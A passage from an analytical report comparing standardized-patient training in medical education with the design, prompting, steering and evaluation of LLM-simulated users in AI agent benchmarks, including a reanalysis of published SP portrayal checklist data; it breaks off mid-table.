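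Case-writing guides say little about how strong an emotion should be, and even less about overacting. Under the case-development standards of Lewis and colleagues, case writers need to specify the patient's demeanor, but not its intensity or a limit on it. CSTAR's *Information for Standardized Patient*, a form from a simulation center in Ontario, has a space for emotional tone, with the suggestions "pleasant, irritable, anxious". NOSM's *Tips on Being a Successful Standardized Patient* (2017) advises SPs to "feel the pain or emotion!" Upstate wants SPs to vary their emotional response to suit the learner, which makes sense in teaching, but in an examination would give candidates different patients.

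Peters and colleagues come closest to giving a warning. They recommend describing personality with an established model, such as the Big Five traits, partly "to minimize over-interpretations". They also caution that too detailed a biography can make a character impossible to play. Yet one of their examples of a patient's conduct is "stubborn and aggressive because the current therapy was unsuccessful", which gives a reason for the aggression but no limit on it. Counts and ceilings therefore look more like the good practice of particular case writers than a rule of the profession.

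A simulated customer in a text chat has to put into words, or leave out, whatever an SP would show with her face, voice, posture or silence. This may be one reason why some models write sobs between asterisks. The limits in a chat role therefore have to apply to what the customer writes.

### Separating the task from the manner

An author has to separate a patient's manner from the facts of the case before limiting that manner. Medical educators sometimes make this separation. For *Student characteristics associated with interpersonal skills in medical consultations*, Bellier, Chaffanjon and colleagues (2022) prepared seven clinical problems and, separately, seven profiles of patient behavior based on personality or character. Their actors rehearsed one or two cases, and the profile came from a list just before each consultation, so the same illness could be paired with different temperaments.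 The study shows that the method is workable, but it measured the students' skills, not how accurately the actors portrayed the temperaments.

Zhu and colleagues did something similar when they took the directives out of τ-bench. They had to split some instructions mid-sentence. For example, from "Be insistent about getting a full refund to your PayPal account", they kept the refund and the account in the task and removed the insistence. The task now covers only what the customer says, so they add a second block to the prompt after it to specify how she says it.

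An evaluator can then change the customer's manner without rewriting the task or its correct answer. But the separation is never complete, because a terse customer may leave out a fact that the agent needs.

### Profiles from real users' messages

Zhu and colleagues filled the second block with profiles of real people, 7,275 in all. They had GPT-4o read people's conversations in WildChat and describe each user's habits in up to 15 commands, each paired with examples. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" to indicate hesitation, and its examples are the user's own words, such as "hmm i think the older people". The examples are meant to show how strong each habit is.

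To test them, Zhu and colleagues used 600 real conversations by 504 people. GPT-4o extracted each user's goal from the first ten messages. It then simulated the user pursuing that goal in two new conversations, once given only the goal and once given the profile too. GPT-4o also compared each new conversation with the real one and judged whether they matched on five dimensions. The table gives the percentage of matches.

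| Dimension | Goal only | Goal and profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and emotion | 7.2 | 39.0 |
| Wording and style | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| Technical knowledge | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| Way of giving information | 7.7 | 36.0 |
| Pacing | 6.5 | 32.0 |
| Average | 24.2 | 45.3 |

Technical knowledge matched almost every time with or without a profile, so it raises both averages. Excluding it, adding a profile raises the match rate from 6.9% to 33.3%, which still leaves two in three comparisons without a match. Style remained the hardest to imitate. Even with a profile and an instruction not to tidy up the writing, GPT-4o rarely wrote as untidily as the real user.

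In conversations about technology, the profiles lowered the match on technical knowledge from 99% to 89%. Zhu and colleagues explain that a profile describes a person's average behavior, so a command such as "Use medical and technical terminology accurately" can make the simulated user more expert than the real one was in that conversation. This resembles directive amplification, although the command came from the real user's own messages.

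#### Do examples prevent caricature?

Zhu and colleagues argue that commands alone can lead to caricature and that examples keep each trait at the user's real level. If this is right, a designer could fix the strength of an emotion by quoting a few real customers.

The evidence is three printed cases. Each compares a real message with simulated ones written with and without a profile, so none compares commands alone with commands plus examples. In one case, the message written with the profile may be a caricature. The real user appears to have pasted in the transcript of a spoken answer, full of "hmm" and repeated words, for the chatbot to revise. The simulated user put the "hmm" into the request itself, but someone who says "hmm" when speaking doesn't necessarily type it.

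The 600 conversations contain some indirect evidence about whether examples help. To keep the simulator from copying the answer, Zhu and colleagues removed any example that came from the conversation they were testing. In 150 cases the user had no other conversation, so the simulator had only the commands. Style matched in 17.0% of travel conversations, 41% of which had no examples left, and in 30.0% of business conversations, 24% of which had none. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that examples help.

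The technology conversations point the other way. Only 12% of those cases had lost all their examples, yet the match rate on the four dimensions other than knowledge works out to about 25%, below the 33% for the whole set. The exaggerated expertise also appeared there, even though most simulators still had examples. The subjects differ in other ways, so neither comparison is conclusive. A "no match" verdict also doesn't show whether the simulator overdid or underdid a trait. A direct test would give a simulator the same users' commands with and without the examples and count how often each version exaggerated a trait.

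In an earlier study by Nudo and colleagues, simulated X users each had 30 real tweets to imitate but were still more extreme than the people who wrote those tweets.

#### One model in every role

GPT-4o wrote the profiles, played both the user and the agent, and judged the results. It was a reasonable choice for the agent because the real users had been talking to GPT-4o. It is harder to defend as the judge, because it may have recognized the traits it had put in the profiles and overlooked those it had missed when writing them. Human readers could check a sample of the pairs. They could also compare two real conversations by the same person, since people vary and even a perfect simulator wouldn't match every time.

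The profiles also have little to do with emotion. GPT-4o looked for habits in capitalization, punctuation, message length, formality, technical vocabulary, greetings, emoji and the number of requests per message. Such a profile may make a simulated customer type like a real person, but it doesn't specify how upset she is. The better match on personality and emotion may have come mostly from short, plain messages that no longer sounded like a cheerful assistant.

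### How real profiles changed agents' success

Zhu and colleagues then randomly assigned profiles to the customers in τ-bench, in three separate runs. The agent's average success fell from 48.3% to 45.1% on airline tasks and from 68.4% to 64.9% on shop tasks, compared with tasks that had neither directives nor profiles. For each simulator model, the best and worst runs differed by an average of 8.0 points for the airline and 5.9 for the shop, so the pairing of profiles with tasks mattered more than the average effect.

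The effect also varied by model. With gpt-oss-20b as the customer, the agent's success rate rose by 7.3 points on airline tasks and fell by 15.5 on retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall to this model's tendency to ignore system messages, but if it had ignored its profile, the agent's success rate should have been about the same with and without one. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the customer, the success rate on retail tasks rose by 3.5 points. By default, this model revealed information that the customer was supposed to withhold, and a terse profile prevented this.

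To find out why agents failed, Zhu and colleagues read conversations from tasks that the agent completed when the user had no profile but failed when the user had one. In one airline task, the passenger wanted to cancel two reservations. With a terse profile, she asked the agent to cancel "the reservations as listed", and it cancelled four. In another, a passenger who wanted compensation wrote "GIMME A REFUND PLS", and the agent treated this as a request to cancel. With a hesitant profile, a passenger who was supposed to insist on a refund five times and never accept a cancellation agreed to cancel at the first attempt.

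Zhu and colleagues regard such failures as a realistic stress test. Real customers leave things out, and an agent about to cancel four reservations should probably check first. But a refund isn't compensation, so the profile had changed the request as well as its tone. In the last case the simulated passenger disobeyed the instructions, so the agent's failure isn't evidence about its skill. The prompt may have contributed by giving the profile the "HIGHEST priority". A safer prompt would put the facts and required actions first, and apply the manner only where it doesn't interfere with them.

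### Rules that permit a behavior

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on errands across simulated services such as email and calendars. Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the user, who has details that the agent must ask for. Instructions about the user's goal override the general rules of behavior.

The prompt limits corrections of the agent most carefully. The user may correct the agent only if she hasn't already given the information, the agent has named a specific value, that value conflicts with her goal, and the agent hasn't yet acted on it. Even then, correcting the agent is optional, and the model should default to silence in doubtful cases. The prompt includes sample corrections, such as "Actually, make it 1 hour", and bans openings such as "Why did you...".

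These rules resemble Petra's optional question about what happens next, but they solve a different problem. A model that follows instructions closely may treat the description "corrects mistakes" as a demand and correct everything, whereas an SP given the same description knows that people let many mistakes pass.

Human reviewers found no rule violations in 97 of 100 conversations. Yang and colleagues contrast this with τ-bench's simulator, for which later researchers found errors in 40–47% of conversations. Some of the difference must come from the MultiVerse user's simpler job, which is mostly answering questions.

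The reviewers, however, checked whether the simulator followed its rules, not whether its behavior was realistic. The same rules make the user "too lazy" to repeat herself, so she won't restate a detail even when the agent asks for it. Few people who wanted the errand done would refuse. A precise rule can therefore hold a trait at an exaggerated level as consistently as at a realistic one.

*CRAB-Bench* (Wang, Sivaraman and Li, 2026), a test of agents that book trips, uses handwritten descriptions of emotional users. Its impatient user is "in a hurry and slightly irritable". She becomes curt if the agent asks too many questions or makes mistakes, and shows "brief frustration" when things go wrong. A further rule allows at most one short expression of doubt per message and bans lines such as "maybe I'm cursed". GPT-4o wrote almost exactly that line when it played the customer with the luggage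 set. The role has a mild adverb ("slightly"), triggers and a limit, so it is much closer to an SP case than "extremely distraught" is.

The case for its realism rests on Zhou and colleagues' comparison of simulators with people. Wang and colleagues took the four kinds of behavior that their rules cover from that study, but wrote the personas' wording themselves, and they acknowledge that the simulators inherit known calibration problems. When these users replaced a generic one, the success rates of four agents fell by 19% to 57% of their original level. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent's success with people was at most 18% below its success with any simulator. The new users may therefore be harder to serve than people are, but this is only a hint because the two studies used different tasks and agents.

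One reason for suspicion is that the simulated user gave up early in about a quarter of the failures to reach a valid booking. Someone writing a persona by hand has to guess at numbers like how soon a real traveler would give up.

### Frequencies from real sessions

For *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) took some of these numbers from records. The benchmark tests agents that fix software bugs in conversation with a simulated developer. Its eight personas combine a clear or vague description of the problem with one of four views of its cause: none, a correct one, a mistaken one that the developer drops when the agent gives a good reason, or a mistaken one that the developer holds until there is hard evidence.

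They then had a language model label 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant and kept the 13,530 in which code changed. In 53.0% of these sessions, the developer began by describing the problem clearly, without giving a view of its cause. In another 22.9%, the developer described it vaguely and also gave no view of the cause. The developer began with a mistaken view of the cause in fewer than 3%.

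The simulator draws its first persona from these frequencies. At each later turn, it draws the next one from

P(pₜ₊₁ | pₜ, p₁)

where pₜ is the current persona and p₁ the opening one. The sessions supplied these probabilities too. Wu and colleagues draw the whole sequence before the test begins, so every agent meets the same changes of manner on a given task. The facts that the developer may reveal are in a separate, fixed list.

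Designers without such records can easily choose an unusual user. Many benchmarks simulate a user who always describes the problem clearly and is right about its cause. Users did this for five turns on the same issue in only 0.72% of the real sessions. When Wu and colleagues ran 50 tasks with this ideal user and with the user whose behavior changes, three of four agents scored higher with the ideal user.

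The records determine how often each persona appears, but not how strongly it comes across. Wu and colleagues wrote the persona definitions themselves, and they chose "The export looks off" to represent a vague complaint. Reviewers read simulated turns from every task and judged whether a user could plausibly say them, which is a weaker test than comparing them with what users actually said. To simulate a distraught customer, a designer would need to know what share of customers are distraught and what those customers type.

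### Rewriting "You are extremely distraught"

Suppose a customer wants to return a dress because a wedding has been cancelled. The shop accepts returns for any reason, so her distress can't change the correct database entry. The role in the table combines the fixed opening from Petra's script, the ceiling and count from the memory-loss case, and the optional behavior from MultiVerse.

| Part of the role | Instruction to the simulator | Does it need data? |
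|---|---|---|
| Facts | You have the order number and want the refund on your original card. Give each detail when the agent asks for it. | No, the task supplies them. |
| Opening line | "Hi, I need to return a dress. The wedding's off." | Yes: do upset customers give the reason at once? |
| State | You are upset about the wedding, but you can answer questions and want to get this done. | Yes: are very distressed customers this composed? |
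| Triggers | You may mention how you feel if the agent asks for a reason, makes you repeat something or refuses the return. You don't have to. | Yes: what prompts customers to do this? |
| Count | Mention it in no more than two messages, in one short sentence each time. Otherwise, answer plainly. | Yes: the number two is a guess. |
| Limits | Don't write actions between asterisks, describe yourself crying or beg. | Not for the asterisks. Some real customers may beg. |
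| Sample lines | "Sorry, it's been an awful week." "I already gave you that." | Yes: real messages should replace both. |
| Unscripted questions | Say that you don't know. | No, this is a choice about control. |
| Giving up | If the agent refuses twice, ask once for a human colleague, then end the chat. | Yes, and it can change the agent's score. |

A designer could get most of the missing numbers from a shop's own chat records. Reviewers would pick out the customers who seem very distressed, count how many of their messages mention the distress, and note what came just before and how the chat ended. Suppose 70% of these customers never mentioned their distress, 20% did so once and 10% twice. The designer could then use these proportions to draw zero, one or two mentions for each task before the test, as Wu and colleagues draw their personas, and put that number in the prompt. If the prompt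 said "no more than two" instead, the model might use both mentions every time.

The sample lines should be ordinary. A designer searching the records will notice the most desperate messages first, and a model given these as samples may treat them as typical, as happened with angry posts in Nudo and colleagues' study. Several samples are better than one, because a model may repeat a single line word for word.

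The records may not support the word "extremely". The most distressed customers may write less than others, or call instead. If so, a faithful rewrite would look disappointingly mild beside the original directive, but the designer should not strengthen it.

None of these projects compared a bounded emotional role with one described only by an adjective on the same tasks. Until someone does, the rewritten customer role is more specific but still a guess, and it needs the same comparison with people as the role it replaces.

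## Rehearsing and correcting the performance

Even a carefully written role may be played too strongly at first. SP programs catch this in rehearsal, where a trainer compares the performance with the case and asks for changes until the SP is ready for students. Designers of simulated users can edit the prompt, adjust numbers inside the model or train it further. These methods differ in how well they can weaken an emotion without changing anything else.

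### From first reading to clearance

Peggy Wallace's *Coaching Standardized Patients* (2006), a handbook for trainers, divides the preparation into four sessions and a practice examination. In the first session, the SPs study the case. In the second they learn the checklist they will use to score students, and in the third they combine performance, scoring and written feedback. The fourth is a dress rehearsal, where a clinician checks that the patient seems authentic.

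A later handbook, *Comprehensive Healthcare Simulation*, edited by Gliva-McConvey, Nicholas and Clark, describes the work in more detail. The trainer begins with who the patient is rather than the symptoms. Each SP describes the patient, and the trainer corrects anything that doesn't fit the case. SPs sharing a role agree on common wording for it. They also answer questions that no script covers, such as what car the patient drives, and explain their answers to one another. If an SP says she answered as she would in her own life, the trainer knows she hasn't yet taken on the group's picture of the patient.

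Next, the SPs work on the facts of the case. They practice giving the same opening line in reply to any first question, and learn how much to reveal when a student uses jargon or asks two questions at once. They may watch an experienced SP or a video to see the standard to aim for. At Tufts, according to Tufts Now, SPs watch recordings of others performing the same case. Then they role-play, with the trainer or another SP playing the student.

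Some programs bring in a clinician to rehearse with the SPs. *An educational intervention to facilitate appropriate subspecialty referrals* describes SPs who played parents discussing referral to a specialist. Two of the researchers coached the SPs on their emotional behavior. A senior cardiology fellow then played the young doctor, and they repeated and discussed the scenes until the SPs responded in a standard way. In a Moroccan nursing course, described in *Effectiveness of Simulation with a Standardized Patient on Knowledge Acquisition*, SPs completed at least five supervised trials, and the supervisors made small adjustments.

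At the dress rehearsal, each SP ideally performs several complete encounters using questions from real student interviews, and anyone who is still inaccurate gets more training. In their standards, Lewis and colleagues also call for "repeated practice and targeted feedback" but don't specify how much.

### How much training programs give

Rosalind Franklin University estimates that studying and practicing one case takes 6 to 30 hours, depending on its complexity. Published programs vary even more. Yauger, Konopasky and Battista (2020), in *Reliability in Healthcare Simulation Setting*, reviewed 50 articles and found only six that explicitly discussed how reliably a simulation could be repeated. Three of these appear in the table.

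Another program, described by Eltrass, Abdelfattah and colleagues (2026) in *The effect of de-escalation simulation training on empowerment and confidence*, trained SPs to play aggressive patients for nursing students in Egypt. A German project, described in *Training supported by simulated persons*, prepared SPs for conversations about future medical care. *Higher rates of mental health screening of adolescents recorded after provider training* describes actors who helped train staff at a Kenyan HIV clinic. The longest preparation was for a cancer pain study by Elias, Shields and colleagues (2017), *The social and behavioral influences (SBI) study*.

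| Program | Role | Training | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| British general practice examination, in Yauger and colleagues | Patients in the examination | 1 hour, just before the examination | SPs and an observer agree on opening line, demeanor and cues |
| *Training supported by simulated persons* | People planning their future care | Half a day per role | Practice conversations with a specialist coach |
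| Eltrass and colleagues | Aggressive psychiatric patients | 6 hours | Joint rehearsal, coaching and a portrayal checklist |
| Gude and colleagues | Woman who fears bowel cancer | 1 day | Four actresses train together with a theatre instructor |
| Nursing communication study, in Yauger and colleagues | Patients who also score students | 8.5 hours | Trainers evaluate both acting and scoring |
| Depression study, in Yauger and colleagues | Patients with depression | 13 hours | Visits to a psychiatric clinic, and a repeat test a week later |
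| *Higher rates of mental health screening* | Young women seeking HIV services | 3 days | Video calls with an expert trainer |
| Elias and colleagues | Men with lung cancer | 50 hours | Trial visits with clinicians |

The hours are only roughly comparable because some totals include learning to score students, and experienced SPs need less preparation for a new case. The University of Pittsburgh, for instance, gives its SPs 16 hours of general training, according to *A Simulated Patient Protocol for Implementing Evidence-Based Practices in Health Care Delivery*.

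Elias and colleagues needed so much training because their SPs visited doctors who didn't know which patient was an actor. They tested whether doctors treat pain differently in black and white patients, and whether a more active patient changes this. The patients had to be the same apart from race and activity. The active patient brought a list of questions, expressed at least one concern about side effects or a change of prescription, and interrupted the doctor at least once.

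An active patient can easily become aggressive, so trainers used trial visits to adjust the role until the patient no longer seemed demanding or appeared to question the doctor's competence. Their rating scale covered tone of voice and level of emotion as well as facts, and they kept using recordings to correct the SPs after the real visits began.

### Turning down an emotion

The handbook edited by Gliva-McConvey and colleagues describes a method for correcting overacting. The trainer and SPs build a numerical scale for each emotion and agree on how the patient behaves at each level. On a sample anger scale from 0 to 5, a patient at level 3 is irritated and sarcastic and gives curt answers, but a skilled student can still calm her. At level 4 she glares, interrupts and uses silence aggressively. At level 5 she may pace the room or move into the student's personal space.

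The trainer can then tell an SP that she gave a good 5 but the case needs a 3. The SP doesn't have to guess how much less angry to be, because the group has already described a 3. Trainers also use the scale to make portrayals consistent across a group. In one exercise, SPs stand in a circle with their eyes closed and show back pain at level 6, then open their eyes and see how much their portrayals differ.

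This is a sensible method, but the evidence for it is mostly professional experience. None of these programs appears to have measured how strongly SPs played an emotion before and after a correction. Eltrass and colleagues report consistent portrayals, but their experiment compared students who did and didn't take part in the simulations, so it doesn't show how the coaching affected the portrayals. Baig and colleagues recommend more training in emotion, facial expression and body language, and note that examinations don't regularly assess SPs' portrayals.

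Corrections may also wear off. According to Yauger and colleagues, one project that prepared child actors for the British general practice examination found that the children embellished their performances over time. The examination's organizers gave adult role-players a short briefing at the start of every day to remind them what was expected and deal with problems from the day before.

### Editing the prompt

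The nearest equivalent to a trainer's note is a change to the prompt. The designer measures the simulated user's behavior, edits the prompt and runs the conversation again. Zhou and colleagues made a single edit of this kind, a persona prompt that made the customer less polite but too uncertain. A trainer would have gone on to correct the uncertainty.

Prompts with information about a particular person can do much better. Jeong and colleagues tested this with SimulatorArena, a benchmark that compares simulated students' conversations with a mathematics tutor to those of real students. A language model rated their similarity from 1 to 5 in writing style and in interaction, such as how the student approached a problem. The table shows the results for Qwen 3.5 9B. In the last four rows, Qwen reasoned before it replied.

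| Instructions and settings | Writing | Interaction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as a confused student | 2.10 | 3.13 | 2.61 |
| The same, with steering toward the user role | 2.33 | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Reason first | 2.10 | 3.03 | 2.57 |
| Reason first, with the real student's message length | 2.53 | 3.23 | 2.88 |
| Reason first, with the real student's profile | 3.26 | 3.61 | 3.43 |
| Reason first, with profile and message length | 3.39 | 3.61 | 3.50 |

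The profile covered the student's writing style, interaction style and knowledge. Together with message length, it raised the overall score from 2.57 to 3.50. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash also improved, to 3.59 and 3.73. These prompts had the unusual advantage of describing the same student whose conversation served as the standard. The results show that a model can use a detailed correction when the designer knows exactly what the person was like, but nobody has that information about an invented distraught customer.

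#### Experts' comments as written rules

In Roleplay-doh, a mental-health study that Louie and colleagues published in 2024, an expert takes the trainer's role and comments on a simulated patient's replies. The system turns the comments into written principles that the model must follow in later conversations. For example, a remark that the patient opens up too quickly could become a rule to hold back until the counselor has earned some trust.

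In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) compared Roleplay-doh with their own system, also called SimAI. When GPT-5 rated how well conversations matched the assigned patient profiles, Roleplay-doh scored 0.994 out of 1 and SimAI 0.941. SimAI's patients varied much more across repeated runs of the same short profile. Li and colleagues count this variety as a strength, and it is one for trainees who need to meet many kinds of patients. Roleplay-doh's consistency could be more useful in an examination, where every candidate should meet the same patient.

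SimAI replaces the trainer with a second model, the Observer, which reads a patient's profile and draws a network of thoughts, emotions, behaviors, physical sensations and outside events. An arrow from fear to difficulty concentrating, for instance, means that fear causes the difficulty. The Actor, the model that plays the patient, receives this network in its instructions. The Observer then reads the finished conversation and tries to reconstruct the network. Training makes the Actor favor conversations from which the Observer can recover more of the original network.

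This is a form of rehearsal with correction, and the Actor retains what it learns because training changes the model itself. But the Observer's score is based on which factors affect one another, not how strongly the patient shows them. An Actor might therefore score well by making every link obvious, although Li and colleagues instructed it not to state the links outright.

The human evaluation suggests that this didn't happen often enough to spoil the performance. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees each wrote a profile of a patient with a condition they knew well, then interviewed four simulators playing that patient for 15 minutes each, without knowing which system was which. SimAI had the highest average authenticity rating, 4.60 out of 5. One evaluator praised the short, exhausted replies it gave as a severely depressed patient, such as "Numb" and "Not sure".

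However, SimAI scored 3.87 for staying in role, while the best of the other systems scored 4.47. The ratings also depend on the evaluators' idea of what such patients are like. Li and colleagues caution that perceived realism doesn't show that the networks match what drives real patients' behavior.

### Setting the strength with a number

A written rule doesn't set how strongly the model follows it. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents TraitBasis, a method that lets the designer set the strength of a trait by changing the model's internal activations. Like Jeong and colleagues' method for the user role, it averages the difference between two sets of activations and adds some of it back while the model is writing. The activations come from pairs of replies to the same message that differ only in the trait, such as how impatient they are. A larger α,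 the amount added, should produce a more impatient user. One pair wasn't enough to find a reliable direction for the trait, and more than four brought no further benefit. The pairs only have to locate impatience in the model, which has already learned the concept from text.

He and colleagues tested impatience, skepticism, confusion and incoherence in 20 situations. Annotators read two conversations, one with the trait set low and one with it set high, and chose the one that showed it more strongly. They chose correctly for 97.5% of the TraitBasis pairs, 95% of the pairs from a model fine-tuned on conversations labeled by trait, and 75% of the pairs from prompted users. With 80 pairs per method, TraitBasis beat fine-tuning by only two pairs.

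The advantage over prompting is much larger, but the comparison wasn't quite fair to either method because they used different models. GPT-4.1 played the prompted users, while TraitBasis used the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The low setting was also a neutral user, and telling neutral from very impatient is easier than telling a 3 from a 4, which a trainer needs to do to correct an overplayed emotion. When the researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell to 73.75%.

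Annotators also judged which of two conversations showed the trait more realistically, and TraitBasis won about 63% of its comparisons. The annotators had no real customers' messages for reference, so they could have rated a vivid performance above an ordinary one. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the same pairs and ranked the fine-tuned model first.

In one printed example, the instruction describes an airline passenger as "emotional and a bit angry", but willing to cooperate. Without added skepticism, the simulated passenger asks for help and agrees to the agent's plan. With skepticism added, he asks, "Why should I even bother giving you all these details?" He eventually provides his user ID but says he won't cooperate any further. He no longer matches the instruction, and the method includes no check for this.

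A designer could choose a smaller α, but nobody has established what value produces the impatience of an ordinary delayed passenger. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which companies generally don't provide when they offer their models only as an online service.

#### Steering toward the user role

Jeong and colleagues' user-role vector steers the model toward acting like users in general rather than toward a single trait. All of its gain in the SimulatorArena table came from writing style.

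Interaction didn't improve because steering made the model exaggerate students' doubts and mistakes, and barely reduced its excessive requests for clarification. Real students asked for clarification in 37.1% of their messages, while the model did so in 75.1% without steering and 73.2% with it. In a separate test on 735 real conversations, the model had to predict when the user would give up. With steering, it gave up before the real user did in 67% of conversations, up from 48% without it.

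Steering with the vector also made the traits in individual profiles less clear. When the prompt already described a student's writing style, full-strength steering lowered overall similarity from 3.49 to 3.20. A language model ranked the steered and unsteered versions by how clearly they showed the profile's traits, most often placing the unsteered version first and the most strongly steered one last. Similarly, a trainer who asked an actress to be "more like a patient" might make her less like the particular patient she was playing.

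### Training on human conversations

A model can also learn to play users from real conversations. In fine-tuning, the developer gives it the earlier part of a conversation and changes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to make the user's actual next message more probable. Over many conversations, the model learns how people phrase requests, what they leave out and how often they complain, without anyone describing these habits.

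Prompted models still behave quite differently from the users they simulate. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares simulated and real users on several measures, including Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 means that two groups behave identically. In conversations about coding, real users scored 0.321, while nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 0.627 and 0.676. The measure doesn't distinguish exaggeration from other departures from human behavior.

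*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tests whether fine-tuning a user simulator leads to better assistants. The researchers trained copies of the same assistant through conversations with different simulators. One simulator was a model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. They then asked 283 people to talk with the assistants and say which they preferred.

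The assistant trained with the role-playing model did no better than the untrained one, winning 50.6% of comparisons. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned model won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing model. On a separate set of real tasks, adding personas to the role-playing model, such as an impatient user, helped but didn't bring its results up to those of the fine-tuned model. Larger models brought clear improvement only when they were fine-tuned.

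These results support learning from real users only indirectly, because people rated the assistants rather than the simulated users. The experiment therefore can't show whether fine-tuning removed exaggeration. The fine-tuned simulator also receives only a goal, with no description of mood, so it may produce an ordinary range of users without letting an evaluator request a distressed one.

He and colleagues trained a model to respond to such requests. They drew 20,000 conversations from two collections, but these rarely showed impatience, skepticism, confusion or incoherence, so they repeated the rarer examples and had GPT-5 rewrite a few of them. This made the traits easier to learn, but the training data no longer reflected how common or how strong they are among real customers. If strong impatience is rare in support conversations, a benchmark full of very impatient customers does not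 represent typical ones.

*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) combines learning with prompting. Its system, CUE, compresses a person's conversations into a learned numerical representation, then turns that into written persona commands. CUE can also generate new representations to create users who resemble those in the data. Because a general-purpose model carries out the commands, it may still exaggerate them.

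### Does a correction carry over?

If a trainer tells an actress that her distress was a 5 and the case needs a 3, she remembers the note at the next performance and knows from experience what to tone down. A prompted model keeps nothing from a finished conversation, so the correction has to go into the prompt as another directive. An instruction to sound "less desperate" may lead the model to display a brave struggle against desperation, much as Zhou and colleagues' request for uncertainty produced too much uncertainty.

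The part of this argument about memory is weaker than it looks. SPs forget and embellish too, which is why programs hold daily briefings. *Training supported by simulated persons* describes how the group in the German project wrote corrections into the script and summarized each character on an "identity card" with suggestions for body language and expression, which the SPs kept using during the courses. Correcting a prompt serves much the same purpose as correcting a script. A model whose weights, prompt and settings stay fixed won't embellish the role from one week to the next, although it may still drift from the role during a long conversation.

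A model can also rehearse far more than any actor. At τ-bench's 2024 cost of 23 cents per task for the simulated user, a designer could try ten versions of a correction on a hundred tasks each for $230, measure the results and keep the best. Even if the model didn't understand the instruction "less", the designer could find wording that reduces the exaggeration by trial and error.

This answers the objection only if the designer knows what to aim for. A trainer can recognize an overplayed emotion, but an automated search optimizes whatever measure the designer gives it. If that measure is the number of frustration words, the search may select a simulated customer who uses none of them and begs instead. A search can also correct one behavior while making another worse, as steering did with the simulated students. Data from real customers would therefore provide some of the guidance that an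 actress gets from experience. The designer should also keep some tasks out of the rehearsals, because a correction that works on familiar tasks may fail on new ones.

No published study appears to have put an LLM user simulator through an SP training program and measured its portrayal before and after. Roleplay-doh comes closest because it uses expert comments, but it doesn't include joint calibration on an emotion scale or a formal clearance to perform.

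A direct test could have actors and models play the same upset customers in a text chat, while trainers who didn't know which was which rated the strength of the emotion. Some performers would then receive only the instruction to be less upset, and others would receive a description of the required level, such as short answers and at most one complaint. Both groups would play new customers, and the researchers would check whether anything besides the emotion had changed. If actors improved with either instruction but models improved only with the description, the models' problem would be turning "less upset" into specific behavior, and a more specific correction could solve it. If the models still overacted with the description, designers would have more reason to change the model than to keep rewriting its prompt.

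## Scoring the portrayal with a checklist

A trainer who tells an SP that her anger was a 5 and should be a 3 is already scoring the performance. A portrayal checklist makes that judgment easier to repeat. It lists observable items that a rater uses to score a performance against the case. A program can use one to decide whether an SP is ready for an examination, or to measure how much several SPs differ in the same role.

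The portrayal checklist covers the patient's side of the exchange, and the examiner scores the candidate on a separate checklist. At a chest-pain station, for example, the candidate might earn a mark for asking about smoking. The portrayal checklist might include whether the patient waited for that question before mentioning smoking and whether he sounded worried.

The checklist items come from the case. Baig and colleagues, for example, based theirs on their SPs' training booklets. Their study is one of the few to score SPs' acting item by item in a real examination, and its published counts are detailed enough to check.

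### Four versions of one chest-pain patient

The examination helps decide which doctors trained abroad can enter residency programs in Alberta. To test 142 candidates, the organizers ran each station in four parallel tracks, each with a different SP. Baig and colleagues filmed four of the ten stations: a man with chest pain from acid reflux, a woman with an ectopic pregnancy, a daughter worried about her father's memory, and a teenager asking for contraceptive pills. All 16 SPs at these stations were trained and had worked in a high-stakes OSCE before. The researchers selected six encounters per SP, from the beginning, middle and end of the morning and afternoon sessions. They also filmed the ectopic pregnancy station at a second site, where another trainer had prepared the SPs, and again used six encounters per SP.

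Two physicians watched the recordings and marked each item "yes", "yes, but" or "not done", and a third settled disagreements. The physicians also gave each standardized patient an overall rating from "very poor" to "very good".

One trainer had prepared all four chest-pain SPs for the same role, but they earned a full "yes" on 17%, 50%, 14% and 61% of the items, according to the published totals. Across the stations, the SPs' statements were mostly consistent, while their facial expressions varied most. At the memory-loss station, for example, two SPs had an appropriate expression in all six encounters when answering questions about the father's memory, while another never did.

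The overall ratings were much kinder. Every SP was "ok" or better, including the one with full marks on only 14% of items.

The published totals for the chest-pain station don't match the counts for the individual items. Six items in six encounters give 36 observations per SP. The table compares the published percentages with a recount.

| Chest-pain SP | "Yes", published | "Yes", recounted | "Yes" or "yes, but", published | "Yes" or "yes, but", recounted |
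|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 1 | 17% | 25% | 75% | 83% |
| SP 2 | 50% | 39% | 89% | 78% |
| SP 3 | 14% | 19% | 89% | 67% |
| SP 4 | 61% | 61% | 81% | 81% |

The main finding still holds in the recount, because the share of full marks ranges from 19% to 61%. But SP 3, who tied for the best combined score in the published version, now has the worst.

Three items in the contraception station have identical counts for all four SPs but three different p-values. Identical counts should give identical p-values, so at least some of the published figures must be wrong.

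### Faults counted as successes

One checklist item for the chest-pain case reads "SP gave information without asking for questions on history". A "yes" on this item records a mistake, because the script told SPs to hold back many details until the candidate asked, but the published totals add it to the "yes" marks for good acting.

At the chest-pain station this hardly matters, since only one SP made the mistake, and only once. At the ectopic pregnancy station, the SP with the highest total scored 38 out of 60. She volunteered information about both her complaint and her gynecological history in all six encounters, and these 12 faults accounted for almost a third of her marks. If the faults counted against every SP, she would drop from first of the six to fifth.

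The memory-loss station's totals are the most distorted, because five of its nine items describe volunteering information. The SPs rarely did so, but they earned no marks for holding back. The table reverses the scoring of those five items, so an SP earns the mark by waiting to be asked.

| Memory-loss SP | Published | Faults reversed | Faults reversed, with missing observations |
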